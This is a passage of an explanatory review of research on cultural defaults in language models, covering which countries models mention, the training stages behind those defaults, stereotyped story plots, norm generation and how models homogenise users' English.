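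Among countries where the prompt's language is not official, the models mentioned Japan most often, 13,261 times against 9,518 for the United States. Japan led in five models and tied with the United States in Gemini 2.5 Flash, while GPT-4o-mini and Command-R mentioned the United States more. In English, Japan came up 2,893 times in 10,560 answers, ahead of even the United States at 2,028.

The paper's title overstates the pattern, however. Outside Japanese prompts, Japan came up about once in every 18 answers, and almost half of those mentions were in English, Chinese and Russian. Japan led the United States in 11 of the 22 languages other than English and Japanese, which each favor one of the two countries, and trailed it in the other 11. The ranking also varied by subject, with the United States leading for geography and the economy and Japan falling to third or fourth place for politics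 and history.

### Is this a Western bias?

On factual questions, models tend to assume the United States in particular, but when giving an example of a culture, they often choose Japan. "Western bias" is therefore too simple a description of these results. CROQ is good evidence against the claim that models mainly mention Western countries. But claims of Western bias are often about values, and frequent mentions of a country do not show that a model has adopted its values.

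In *Speak vs. Know* (2026), six models answered World Values Survey questions with no country named. Out of 66 countries and regions, the United States was the closest match for all six models' answers. Japan was the 30th closest for GPT-4.1. Of the eight models in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, only GPT-4 came reasonably close to Japan on Hofstede's dimensions. The DeepSeek models, which a Chinese company developed, were the furthest from China.

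One possible explanation is that a question about "traditional dances" leads the model to name countries that its training text often presents as having a distinctive culture. The same text may describe American customs without a national label. In the terms introduced earlier, Japan would be a marked culture and the United States closer to the unmarked one. No study here tests this directly, but it would explain why a model might choose Japan as its example and still answer a values survey much as Americans do.

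### Which stage of training produces the default?

Developers first pretrain a model on a very large collection of text, which produces a base model that continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers. This is usually followed by preference tuning, which trains it to produce the kinds of answers that people or other models rate higher.

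Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared base and fully tuned versions of eight models in English. Mentions of Japan rose in every model, from an average of 148 per 1,320 questions in the base versions to 341 in the tuned ones. Mentions of the United States rose only from 299 to 343 on average, and fell in four of the eight models. The base models therefore already leaned towards the United States, and most of the lean towards Japan came with tuning.

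The researchers also tested OLMo models, whose developers release versions from between the stages. The table gives the number of mentions in answers to the 1,320 English questions:

| Model | Japan: base | Japan: after supervised fine-tuning | Japan: final | US: base | US: after supervised fine-tuning | US: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 64 | 130 | 163 | 97 | 520 | 566 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 61 | 361 | 221 | 216 | 390 | 368 |
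| OLMo-3-7B | 35 | 395 | 478 | 186 | 212 | 171 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 35 | 453 | 386 | 186 | 213 | 289 |

The largest changes came with supervised fine-tuning, but they did not always favour Japan. OLMo-2-7B moved mainly towards the United States. The OLMo-3 base model gave no usable answer to 608 questions, so its raw counts are misleading. Of its usable answers, 26% mentioned the United States, and this fell to 17% after supervised fine-tuning of OLMo-3-7B. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues did not examine the fine-tuning data, so they cannot explain why the leaning towards Japan appears when it does.

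Base models also need a different prompt, with worked examples that show them what an answer looks like. To check whether this prompt caused the difference, the researchers gave it to three of the tuned OLMo models, and the main leanings remained.

LocQA found a similar pattern for factual questions. Mor-Lan and colleagues gave base and tuned models the same three neutral examples, such as "What is 2+2?", before each question. In every model family, the tuned versions had a higher global bias, though they also tended to treat same-language countries more evenly. Tuned models listed more possible answers, and the increase in global bias closely tracked the increase in answers (a correlation of 0.95). Because the metric counts any mention, longer lists can raise it without making a model more likely to replace local facts. But the models still added the United States to those lists more often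 than chance would predict.

Fine-tuning can also change the opinions a model expresses. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (*Value Drifts*, 2025) trained the same base models on two sets of example answers and tracked their stances on subjects such as immigration. One set, from real ChatGPT conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38 in a small Llama model. The other, a synthetic set of tasks, hardly changed neutrality but raised support for immigration by 0.15. Preference tuning on standard data then made little difference, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly took the same stances. Bhatia and colleagues did not study pretraining, so their results do not show how much of a model's outlook was present before fine-tuning.

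Other evidence points to pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) compared models that shared pretraining with models that shared instruction data. Patterns of cognitive bias (systematic errors of reasoning) depended mostly on pretraining, though cultural defaults may behave differently. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) found that American spelling and vocabulary outnumbered British in all six pretraining collections and all 21 later training datasets it examined. In the later datasets, 76% of the matched words were American. Spelling is very different from law or family customs, but the result makes it unlikely that an American default comes from one stage alone.

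The evidence is consistent with pretraining giving models a broad American leaning and supervised fine-tuning strongly affecting which countries they mention. This account is better supported for the places a model mentions than for the norms it recommends, which neither LocQA nor CROQ measures.

### What happens when the only cue is a name?

Many users reveal their name without saying where they live, as when they ask for help with an email. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, tested how a user's name changes a model's suggestions about food, clothing, traditions and rituals. They took 30 popular first names from each of 30 countries and told four open-weight models, "My name is [name]. Help me with the following questions." They tested GPT-4o-mini with half as many names.

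A model judge checked whether each answer favoured any of the 30 countries. The researchers then subtracted the rate they found without a name:

effect of the name = share of answers favouring the country with the name − share favouring it without the name.

Even when the question named no place, the answers favoured Japan and India most often. These prompts did not tell the model to choose a place, so the result suggests that CROQ's lean towards Japan does not come only from forcing the model to choose.

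Korean, Russian and Indian names had the strongest effects. In Llama, a Korean or Russian name raised the share of answers favouring that country by roughly 40 to 50 percentage points. Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names had little effect, and in some models they slightly reduced the share of suggestions from those countries. Answers about clothing changed most. The average share favouring a given country rose from 7.1% to 12.1% when the prompt included a name from there. For traditions and rituals, it rose from 6.1% to 9.8%. The judge was 95% accurate on 300 answers, not corrected for chance agreement.

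A model's guess from a name can be crude when several countries share that name. For users called Jun, 19.5% of answers favoured Japan, 10.1% China and 2.8% the Philippines. For users called James, 12.2% favoured the United States and 0.6% Canada. A weak effect may mean that the model does not recognise where a name comes from, as in the résumé study described earlier, rather than that it treats people neutrally.

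A model that infers a user's culture from their name can guess wrong. A woman called Ji-woo who grew up in Toronto and asks what to wear to a wedding may not want a hanbok, the traditional Korean dress. But if the model ignores the name, it falls back on its usual suggestions, which may suit a Ji-woo who lives in Busan even less. Stating the culture outright has a drawback too. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models answered local questions better when the prompt named the culture than when it was only written in the local language, but the answers were also more stereotyped.

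How much a wrong guess matters depends on the question. Ji-woo can ignore an unsuitable suggestion about clothes, but she may not notice that advice on registering the marriage follows another country's law. Wang and Suresh recommend that models ask for the location when the rules depend on it, or state at the start which country the answer covers. Asking every time would be tiresome, especially for minor questions such as what to cook for dinner. Pawar and colleagues suggest that models state their assumptions so that users like Ji-woo can correct a wrong guess.

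## What do the stories that models write take for granted?

A model that writes a story has to choose the country, the main character, what goes wrong, who puts it right and what counts as a happy ending. A parent who asks for a bedtime story seldom specifies any of this. Stories can therefore reveal assumptions about norms as well as about places and references, but it is much harder to infer a norm from a plot than a country from a phone number.

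### One plot for 236 nationalities

In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story" and did the same for 235 other nationalities, generating 50 stories for each and 11,800 in total. They included the word "potential" because in early tests without it the model often summarised existing novels.

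In a typical American story, a woman returns to her small hometown after stressful years in the big city. A childhood friend or an elderly neighbour tells her that people are leaving, or that a developer wants to demolish the old buildings. She organises a community event, the town revives, and she decides to stay. In the Norwegian stories, the heroine has often just come back from the city too. She meets a forest spirit who warns her that people and nature are out of balance, and she usually brings the village together to restore the balance. In one Ghanaian story, young people are "absorbed in smartphones and the lure of the city" until the protagonist holds a festival and teaches everyone the old dances. In the Indian stories, some characters leave their village for an education, but many of them return.

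Even stories about war follow this pattern. Most of the Israeli stories feature a friendship between Jewish and Arab neighbours or a child of both communities, and a festival or shared artwork eases the local tension. The Palestinian stories mention soldiers and displacement more openly, but the characters respond by painting murals, planting olive trees and telling stories. Rettberg and Wigers suspect that filtering violent text out of the training data and later safety training both contribute.

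Smaller details also repeat. Twenty of the 50 Norwegian stories are titled "The Whispering Pines", and 23 of the 50 American titles begin with "The Last Train". The local details often reflect an outsider's view of the country. Many Norwegian heroines are named Freya, which is very rare in Norway today, and they live beside fjords in deep pine forests that don't usually grow there.

The evidence for a shared plot comes mainly from reading the stories. Rettberg read the Norwegian, American, Palestinian and Israeli ones closely, sampled those from many other countries, and found little new after about ten from each country. The article does not give the share of the 11,800 stories that follow the plot, so its claim that they "overwhelmingly" do depends on the readers' judgment. The repeated titles at least show that this model repeats itself a great deal.

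The evidence also comes from one small model answering one prompt, and Rettberg and Wigers ask whether the prompt causes the similarity. A request for "an American story" may suggest a story about what makes a place American, and so invite themes of heritage and hometowns that "Write a story" does not.

The researchers could have checked this, because they also generated 50 stories with no nationality in the prompt to see what the default looked like. These are the only such stories in the dataset, and the article never describes them. We therefore learn about what GPT-4o-mini writes when the prompt names a nationality, but almost nothing about what it writes by default.

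### What remains without the cultural words?

If models reuse one story and change the details, removing the details should make the stories more alike. Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested this on five models, including GPT-4o-mini, in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*. They distinguish two ways of adapting a story to a country. In templated localization, Mark buys a sandwich in Chicago after baseball practice and returns the extra change, while Biren buys a samosa in Bangalore after cricket practice and also returns the extra change. In holistic localization, the story itself changes. Biren drives passengers through Mumbai's traffic, finds a bag one of them left behind, and makes a U-turn to return it.

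The researchers asked for children's stories on 125 topics, such as honesty and corruption, for children of 193 nationalities. They took many of the topics from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's work. Each model wrote five stories for every combination of topic and nationality, a total of 120,625 per model, all in English.

They first scored how closely each word goes with each nationality, using normalized pointwise mutual information:

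score = ln[p(word, country) ÷ (p(word) × p(country))] ÷ −ln p(word, country).

Here *p* is a relative frequency. A word scores 0 if it appears in a country's stories exactly as often as expected by chance, and above 0, up to a maximum of 1, if it appears more often. For India, "school" would score near 0 and the name "Aarav" much higher.

Next, they trained a classifier to guess the nationality from the story. On GPT-4o-mini's stories it scored 0.968 out of 1, where random guessing would score 0.005. They then masked the highest-scoring words, a few more each time, until the classifier did no better than guessing. This took between 9 and 17% of the vocabulary, depending on the model. Masking random words lowered the score more slowly. The percentages are shares of the distinct words, not of the full text, so a name that appears 30 times in a story counts once.

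Finally, Bhatt and colleagues compared stories on the same topic for different nationalities. The last three columns show the average overlap between two stories, calculated as the number of four-word sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in both together:

| Model | Vocabulary masked | Original stories | Cultural markers masked | Random words masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
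| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 3.0% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 2.2% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

Masking the cultural markers raised the overlap in every model, while masking random words lowered it. This suggests that they often fill the same slots. The phrase "there lived a young boy named", followed by a local name, appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities. "Loved to play" was followed by baseball for American children, cricket for Indian children and hockey for Canadian children.

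But the overlap is small even after masking, at most about 4%, so these are not copies of one text with the names changed. Overlap in four-word sequences also measures wording, not plot. Two stories in which the heroine goes home to save the village could score zero if they used entirely different words, and two stories that open with a young boy could have nothing else in common.

The classifier result also has a weakness, because Bhatt and colleagues trained the classifier on intact stories and did not retrain it on masked ones. A classifier that can recognise India from "Aarav" is less likely to learn subtler signs, such as how Indian stories tend to end. Its failure on masked stories shows that it relied on the masked words, but other national differences could remain. Some do, since two masked GPT-4o-mini stories for the same nationality overlapped by 2.5%, against 2.1% for different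 nationalities. Training a classifier on the masked stories would give a better estimate of how much difference remains.

Close reading and automatic counting both suggest that the cultural references in GPT-4o-mini's stories change much more from country to country than the plots do. The evidence is weaker for the other four models because neither study examined their plots. If the pattern holds more widely, counting cultural markers will overstate how well a model adapts, because names and sports are the easiest parts of a story to change.

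### Which countries do models mark as traditional?

Before researchers studied whole stories, they studied single sentences. In *CULTURE-GEN*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and two smaller models complete sentences about a neighbour's food, clothes or music. A model might give an Italian neighbour "mushroom risotto" but an Albanian one "traditional Albanian dishes". When GPT-4 described the clothes of people from African, Central Asian, South Asian and Southeast Asian countries, nearly every completion contained the word "traditional" or the nationality. The models also added explanations in brackets more often for some regions, as in "harira (a rich lentil soup)", as if the reader would not know Algerian food. When the prompt gave no nationality, the completions most resembled those for Western European, English-speaking and Nordic countries.

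These models are now old, and a completion of a few words is not a story, but the work is still useful as an early demonstration of markedness. It also drew on *Having Beer after Prayer?*, a study of Arabic by Naous, Ryan and Xu. According to Li and colleagues, that study found that even Arabic training text leans towards Western content, which may help to explain why multilingual models favour Western items.

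*Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known claim of this kind about children's stories. It uses 5,531 English bedtime stories generated by GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral. A typical prompt reads, "I am an Asian parent. Write a bedtime story for my daughter." Other prompts gave the parent one of 28 nationalities or six religions. According to the paper's summary, stories for non-Western children emphasise heritage, tradition and family far more than stories for Western children do.

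Rooein and colleagues calculated which words correlate with which parental backgrounds, and these detailed results support a narrower claim. "Heritage" is a distinctive description of the main character when the parent is African American (a correlation of 0.38) or Jewish (0.48), as is "tradition" when the parent is Jewish (0.42). Neither word is among the top six for any group of nationalities. African characters are "wise" and "clever", and Asian ones are "pure" and "gentle". In the text of the stories, the strongest words are "vast" and "desert" for African parents, "forest" and "dragon" for Asian parents, and "city", "carpet" and "ancient" for Middle Eastern parents. European, North American and South American parents all get a character called Luna.

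Settings are just as predictable. 76% of the stories for Middle Eastern parents took place in a desert, and 99% of those for Tajik parents took place in the mountains. Villages were common for both richer and poorer countries, appearing as the setting in 82% of the stories for Nigerian parents, 82% for Japanese parents and 78% for German parents. These models seem to favor rural settings for bedtime stories in general, while the desert and the carpet depend on the country.

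Rooein and colleagues read 100 stories to check whether the opening reflected the background given in the parent's prompt. In 9% it did not, and most of those stories were set in an English-speaking culture, usually British or American, whatever background the parent had given. That is only about nine stories, but the result fits the evidence from *CULTURE-GEN* on what models write when the prompt doesn't specify a culture.

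All of these stories are in English. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise in eight languages with three small open-weight models, which produced about 350,000 stories. It mainly compared stories for boys with stories for girls. In Llama 3.1 8B, the differences in English had little in common with those in several other languages, and were sometimes reversed. In Qwen3-8B, the differences were similar across most languages. An English result may therefore hold in Arabic for one model but not for another. Since every prompt stated a nationality, the dataset cannot show what either model assumes when none is given.

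### Are the markers offensive?

Some associations, such as a desert, are clichés, but others are insulting. Bhatt and colleagues compared the markers from their stories with SeeGULL, a list of stereotypes about nationalities that people have rated for offensiveness from −1 (not offensive) to 5. They report that the markers for 19 countries are offensive on average. Most of these countries are in the Global South, particularly in Africa and West Asia.

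That average includes only the markers that also appear on the stereotype list, and very few do. In GPT-4o-mini's stories, Australia had the highest share, at under 2% of its markers. Only 61 of the 156 countries that the list covers had any match, and 42 of those had neutral or inoffensive averages. These counts are apparently for this model alone. Some of the worst scores may depend on a single word. The examples given are "violent" for Syria, "beggar" for Bangladesh and "unreliable" for Gambia.

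Word matching also ignores how a story uses the words. "Violent" counts the same whether it describes a Syrian character or a storm, and a story where a child befriends a beggar counts against Bangladesh. The regional pattern is a good reason to read those stories, but it doesn't establish that the cultural details in stories about 19 countries are generally offensive.

### What do Indian readers find wrong?

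People who know a place can judge details that word lists miss. Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *TALES*, began by showing stories about India to 24 people in focus groups and individual surveys. From their comments, the researchers derived seven types of error:

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | A wedding guest wears the *mundavalya*, jewellery that only the couple wear |
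| Unlikely scenario | A street performer plays the sitar |
| Cliché | The smell of filter coffee wakes a South Indian household |
| Oversimplification | "Kolkata fish curry" replaces the name of a particular dish |
| Factual error | A boy rides a camel into the desert at the edge of Jodhpur, where there is none |
| Language error | *Phuphaji*, the word for an uncle, refers to an aunt |
| Logical error | The priest at a temple is called Father Thomas |

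The clichés are often accurate. Many South Indians do drink filter coffee, for example. But the readers objected that the stories relied on what outsiders know about a place, and one said, "I would say the writer is not from India."

Bhagat and colleagues then recruited 108 annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages. Each marked errors in five stories set in a place they knew. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the 540 stories in English and 13 Indian languages. The annotators found at least one error in 88% of the stories, and an average of 5.4 errors per story.

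The 88% includes spelling mistakes and broken logic as well as cultural errors, and one error in a story of about 1,000 words was enough for the story to count. The annotators had been asked to look for errors. They did not read any stories by human authors for comparison, and a novelist from Delhi writing about a village in Manipur might not do much better.

Comparisons within the study are more informative. Stories in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil had 56% more errors than stories in English, and stories in nine languages with fewer digital resources had roughly four times as many. Much of that increase came from language errors. Cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.4 in the nine languages, at least partly because those stories mentioned fewer cultural items. Stories set in places with under 100,000 people contained about one more error than stories set in cities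 of over a million.

A model can also avoid errors by being vague. Llama 3.3 70B made the fewest errors per story, 3.5 compared with 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it mentioned only 46 cultural items per story, while Gemini mentioned 87. Llama got 8.6% of its items wrong, while Gemini got 4.5% wrong. Readers also found Gemini's stories easier to relate to, rating them 4.1 out of 5 and Llama's 3.3.

To test whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge, Bhagat and colleagues turned the errors into 1,683 questions, such as where in Manipur a particular statue stands. On average, the models answered 77% correctly in English and 60% in the Indian languages. Gemini correctly answered 78% of the English questions that came from its own mistakes. Some correct answers were lucky guesses, since 43% of the English questions were true-or-false or multiple-choice. Still, the result agrees with Arif and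 colleagues' finding on everyday advice, where models chose the right norm far more often than they produced it.

*TALES* cannot show whether models default to traditional plots, because its prompts supply them. In one, the model must write about a teenager who feels cut off from their cultural roots until a school project about a legendary hero changes something. A model that follows this instruction will write about rediscovering tradition, whatever it would write by default. Another prompt comes closer to testing norms, because it describes a young person torn between a traditional value and a personal desire and leaves the choice open. Bhagat and colleagues counted the errors in these stories but did not report which one the characters chose.

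### Does a traditional plot express a traditional value?

GPT-4o-mini's stories are full of heritage and homecoming, while Tao and colleagues placed the larger GPT-4o on the secular side of the values map. These results conflict less directly than they seem to, though stories could still lean towards tradition while survey answers lean away from it.

The word "traditional" is part of the difficulty. On the Inglehart–Welzel map, it refers to religion, obedience, respect for authority, national pride and opposition to abortion. The American stories contain no explicit religion or politics. Their heroine often gives up a career she dislikes, becomes an artist or a writer, and organises her neighbours against a developer. A coder who follows the survey items might well place her nearer to self-expression than to tradition, while one who counts festivals and grandmothers would call the same story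 traditional. Researchers have to state their coding rule before they can report which values a plot supports.

The other difficulty is that a story does not have to recommend what it depicts. A model may send its heroine home because it associates Ghana with villages, because short uplifting fiction usually ends in reconciliation, or because it tends to favour community over ambition in whatever it writes. Only the last of these would be a leaning in the model's values. Two comparisons would help to separate them:

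| Why the model writes the homecoming plot | Stories with no country named | Stories people write from the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A stereotype of the named country | Plot is less common | Plot is less common |
| A convention of short fiction | Plot is about as common | Plot is about as common |
| The model's own leaning | Plot is about as common | Plot is less common |

The causes can overlap, and a convention may itself be cultural. American television often tells the story of a woman who leaves the city and finds happiness in her hometown. Rettberg and Wigers cite a *New York Times* analysis of 424 Hallmark channel films, in which 40% of the protagonists returned to the small town where they grew up. If GPT-4o-mini uses this plot for a Ghanaian story, it is applying an American genre by default, even if we can learn nothing from that about its views on family or authority.

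The American stories share the plot, which is evidence against the explanation that the model treats only non-Western countries as traditional. The model may still apply a broader stereotype in which every nation has a village and a heritage to recover. Comparing the 50 unmarked stories with those for named countries could help settle that question. *Metaphors We Compute By* made the same kind of comparison with metaphors.

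The comparisons with human stories are also weak so far. Rettberg and Wigers point out that the best-known Norwegian folktales have the opposite plot. Their hero, Askeladden, leaves home, outwits his opponents, wins the princess and half the kingdom, and never thinks of going back. This is good evidence that the model's plot does not come from those folktales. But folktales and television films are poor matches for a modern story of 1,500 words. Contemporary short stories by Norwegian writers would be a fairer comparison, and stories written by Norwegians from the same prompt would be fairer still. The University of Bergen's *AI Stories* project, which includes Rettberg and Wigers's study, is now examining Scandinavian, Australian and Indian narratives alongside the North American ones that dominate the models.

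A more direct test would give the character a choice without hinting at the answer. For example, a researcher could ask a model for a story about a young woman who is offered a job abroad but whose parents want her to stay. The researcher would repeat the request many times without naming a country and many times for each of several countries, and would also ask human writers in those countries for the same story. Coders who could not see the country would record whether she goes, whether the story rewards her for it, and whose approval the ending depends on. *TALES* already has stories about such a choice, so coding their endings would be an easy way to start.

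## What do models do to texts that come from another culture?

Unlike an invented story, a summary or an edited email has an original to compare it with. Researchers can therefore give a model a text that expresses certain values and see what it adds, drops or changes. If a model summarises a gun-control law as a threat to freedom, for example, the model added that judgement.

### GPT-3's American accent

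Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022), in *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, tested what GPT-3, which OpenAI launched in 2020, does to texts from other cultures. The "accent" refers to the model's values. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which looks back at the study, calls it the model's "normative centre of gravity".

The researchers chose texts from countries and languages they knew, including an Australian firearms law, a speech by Angela Merkel about refugees and an official French report on secularism. They had GPT-3 summarise each text, or explain it to a child in second grade, three to five times.

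Some of the changes look American. Under the Australian firearms law, gun ownership is a privilege that depends on public safety. GPT-3 wrote that all guns would be confiscated and the right to self-defence would end, and that Australians should have their representatives vote against the law. Merkel's passage on what refugees endure became three statements in favour of limiting immigration. Almost every batch contained at least one output with altered values, though the values in a speech by the founder of the #MeToo movement and a UNESCO text on AI and climate change stayed the same.

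The study is better as a source of examples than as a measurement. Johnson and colleagues deliberately chose many texts that conflict with majority opinion in the United States, so a garbled summary had a good chance of moving closer to American views. They also judged the changes themselves and chose which survey figures to compare them with. For the Merkel speech, they compared the 45.2% of Americans who would give jobs to nationals first with the 46.2% of Germans who disagreed with doing so. Because the first figure measures agreement and the second measures disagreement, they do not show that the two countries differ.

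GPT-3 was also a poor summariser. When asked to summarise a speech by Malcolm X, an American, it repeatedly produced a line linking the Democrats to the Ku Klux Klan instead. Johnson and colleagues call their work exploratory, which is fair. A stronger test would need people from each country to write and judge the norms.

### Norms drawn from films

In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with 20 film plots each from China, India, Iran and the United States, all taken from English Wikipedia. For each plot they collected "rules of thumb", which are short sentences that judge an action, such as "It is bad to work all of the time". The paper refers to GPT-4, but the model was GPT-4o, as the title of the first author's thesis confirms (Liu (2025), *A bottom-up framework for cross-cultural evaluation of GPT-4o's social norm biases*).

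Three people from the film's country read each plot and wrote three to five norms they thought their culture would accept. Many now lived in English-speaking countries, so the researchers first showed them pictures of things like their country's flag, historical sites and festivals to bring that culture to mind. GPT-4o wrote five norms per plot with no background stated, and another five when told to answer as someone with that country's cultural background.

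Five other people from the country then rated each norm's accuracy and culture-specificity from 1 to 5, and said whether the norm reinforced a stereotype.

GPT-4o's norms averaged at least 3.8 for accuracy in every country. They matched the human-written norms for India and Iran, but scored 0.2 points lower for China and 0.1 points higher for the United States. Liu and colleagues treat only the Chinese gap as statistically significant, although their p-value for the American gap (.003) would normally count as significant too.

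The model's norms were also more generic than people's, by about 0.17 points on the five-point scale. This is the paper's main finding, but the difference is small, and people's norms were not very specific either. Average specificity ranged from 1.7 to 2.8 across all countries and conditions.

Stating the background made no significant difference to accuracy or specificity, perhaps because the plots already imply it. A story about a man called Rajesh arranging his daughter's marriage suggests India, so the prompts with no stated background are not truly unmarked.

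Raters found stereotypes more often in the human-written norms than in GPT-4o's. People may feel freer to generalise about their own group, and developers train models to avoid stereotypes. But more specific norms tended to get higher stereotype ratings (a correlation of 0.46), so GPT-4o may have avoided some stereotypes just by being vague.

### Is a generic norm a Western norm?

A model can write generic norms without writing Western ones, so these results are not necessarily another sign of a Western default. A generic norm is one that people almost everywhere would accept, such as that it is wrong to betray a friend. A Western norm is one that people in Western countries accept more readily than people elsewhere, such as that it is fine to choose a spouse without asking one's parents.

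Suppose a Chinese film is about a son who gives up his career to care for his father. If the only lesson GPT-4o generates from it is that honesty is good, the output leaves out the norm that Chinese and American viewers might disagree about. That omission makes the output less Chinese without making it more American. If GPT-4o instead wrote that adult children should put their own careers first, that would be evidence of a Western default.

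The ratings suggest that GPT-4o wrote generic norms rather than substituting American ones. People wrote more specific norms than GPT-4o across the four countries, including the United States. If the model had substituted American norms, its norms for American films should have seemed at least as specific as those Americans wrote. The lower accuracy for Chinese films may reflect more than vagueness, but a difference of 0.2 points is weak evidence.

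In a separate test, Liu and colleagues looked for a Western default. They sampled 20 norms from each of the four countries and had GPT-4o rate their accuracy 30 times, first with no background stated and then as a person from each country. They compared the default ratings with each country's ratings using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The default ratings were closest to those GPT-4o gave as an American (0.12), followed by those it gave as an Iranian (0.20), an Indian (0.24) and a Chinese person (0.33).

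This supports an American default more directly than the specificity scores do, but it compares GPT-4o's default answers only with its own imitations of each nationality, and its imitation of a Chinese person was wrong in at least one case. GPT-4o strongly agreed by default that it is bad to work all of the time, but mostly disagreed when answering as a Chinese person. The Chinese annotators moderately agreed. Part of the measured distance from China therefore comes from GPT-4o exaggerating how much Chinese opinion differs from its default, and the default may be no further from the views of real Chinese people than the imitation is.

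Liu and colleagues only had people from a film's own country rate GPT-4o's norms for it. A better test would have people from all four countries rate the same norms. If Americans accepted the norms for Chinese films more readily than Chinese raters did, that would mean the model had shifted the films' values towards American ones, whereas equal acceptance would mean the norms were merely generic.

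### The stereotypes return

The norm about overwork comes from a further test, in which GPT-4o rated 338 norms from the perspective of different countries. Most were those that annotators had found most stereotypical, and the researchers added a few whose opposites are stereotypes. The model had seldom written such norms itself, but it readily predicted that people from the country would hold the stereotypical view:

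| Norm | GPT-4o's prediction | Annotators from that country |
|---|---|---|
| "It is not encouraged to live alone as a young bachelor" | Most Iranians strongly agree | Divided |
| "It is commendable to marry within your own religion" | Indians strongly agree | Strongly agreed |
| "It is bad to work all of the time" | Chinese people mostly disagree | Moderately agreed |

Liu and colleagues conclude that training has hidden the model's stereotypes without removing them. The selected examples support this, but the paper does not report how often the 338 predictions were wrong. The Indian prediction was right, even though annotators considered the norm a stereotype. Predicting that a group holds a view is also different from recommending that view. The errors matter most when someone uses a model in place of survey respondents or asks it what a Chinese colleague is likely to think.

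### Polishing other people's English

Models also change texts when users ask for help with their writing. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) listed 108 words and constructions typical of Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English, then had five small open-weight models edit emails, social media posts and news articles. A model might, for example, change "Kindly do the needful" to "Please complete the task".

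When the prompt asked for more professional and grammatical text, the models removed 53% of these markers. They removed 72% of those that express politeness or social position, such as "Respected sir", 56% of grammatical constructions such as "discuss about", and 37% of distinctive vocabulary. The paper's headline rate of 10.26% is much lower because it is an average per output across three prompts. The collection had only 624 markers in 1,490 texts, so most texts had none to remove.

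The loss of politeness markers matters because "Hello" does not show an Indian superior the same respect as "Respected sir". But the researchers had asked for professional, grammatical text, and a human editor in Mumbai might also have cut some of these phrases. The list also contains no American expressions, so we can't tell from the study whether the models favour American English or make everyone's English more generic. That would require checking whether they remove phrases like "touch base" and "circle back" just as often.

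### Writing with a model's suggestions

The best-known evidence of a shift towards American style is a controlled experiment by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each person wrote at least 50 words in English about their favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

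The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with suggestions from GPT-4o. Whenever these participants paused, up to ten words appeared in grey, which they could accept with the tab key or ignore. The researchers did not name a culture in the model's instructions. In a preliminary check, adding "Give American suggestions" made little difference, because the model already made Western suggestions until the user's text gave it an Indian context.

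To measure how alike the texts were, Agarwal and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The similarity of two lists **a** and **b** is

cosine similarity = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| × |**b**|),

which has a maximum of 1. They also trained a classifier to tell from these numbers whether an Indian or an American had written a text.

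| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Classifier accuracy, all tasks | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Classifier accuracy, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indians who chose an Indian public figure | 13 of 24 (54%) | 16 of 36 (44%) |
| Indians who chose Christmas | 3 of 24 (13%) | 5 of 36 (14%) |
| Indians who chose sushi | 0 of 24 | 3 of 36 |

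The results are most striking for emails. When people wrote with suggestions, the classifier did little better than the 55% it would have scored by always guessing the larger group. The emails contain no references to festivals or dishes, so the change must be in how people wrote. The most likely cause is stock phrases, since GPT-4o often suggested wording such as "finds you well" to both groups.

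Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, showed that similarity scores of this kind can change just because texts get longer or shorter. Text length is unlikely to explain these results, because the groups wrote texts of similar length. Liu and Shu also reviewed five studies that, like this one, compared groups at one point in time using a commercial provider's embeddings, and rated none of them as at risk from this effect.

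Texts from two countries can become more similar because one group moved towards the other or because both moved, so Agarwal and colleagues compared people who had suggestions with people from the other country who did not. Both groups moved towards each other, the Indians somewhat more. Suggestions brought Indian texts 0.22 standard deviations closer to unassisted American ones, and American texts 0.12 standard deviations closer to unassisted Indian ones.

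Part of that difference may come from how much people used the suggestions, which supplied 53% of the characters in the Indians' texts and 42% in the Americans'. Agarwal and colleagues argue that heavier use is itself a cultural difference and that researchers should not adjust for it. That is reasonable for predicting what happens to Indian writing, but it makes it harder to tell whether the suggestions themselves were American in style. The Indians' texts contained about a quarter more suggested text but moved nearly twice as far, so heavier use may not account for the whole gap. Both effects are small, and the thousands of pairs used to measure them come from only 118 people.

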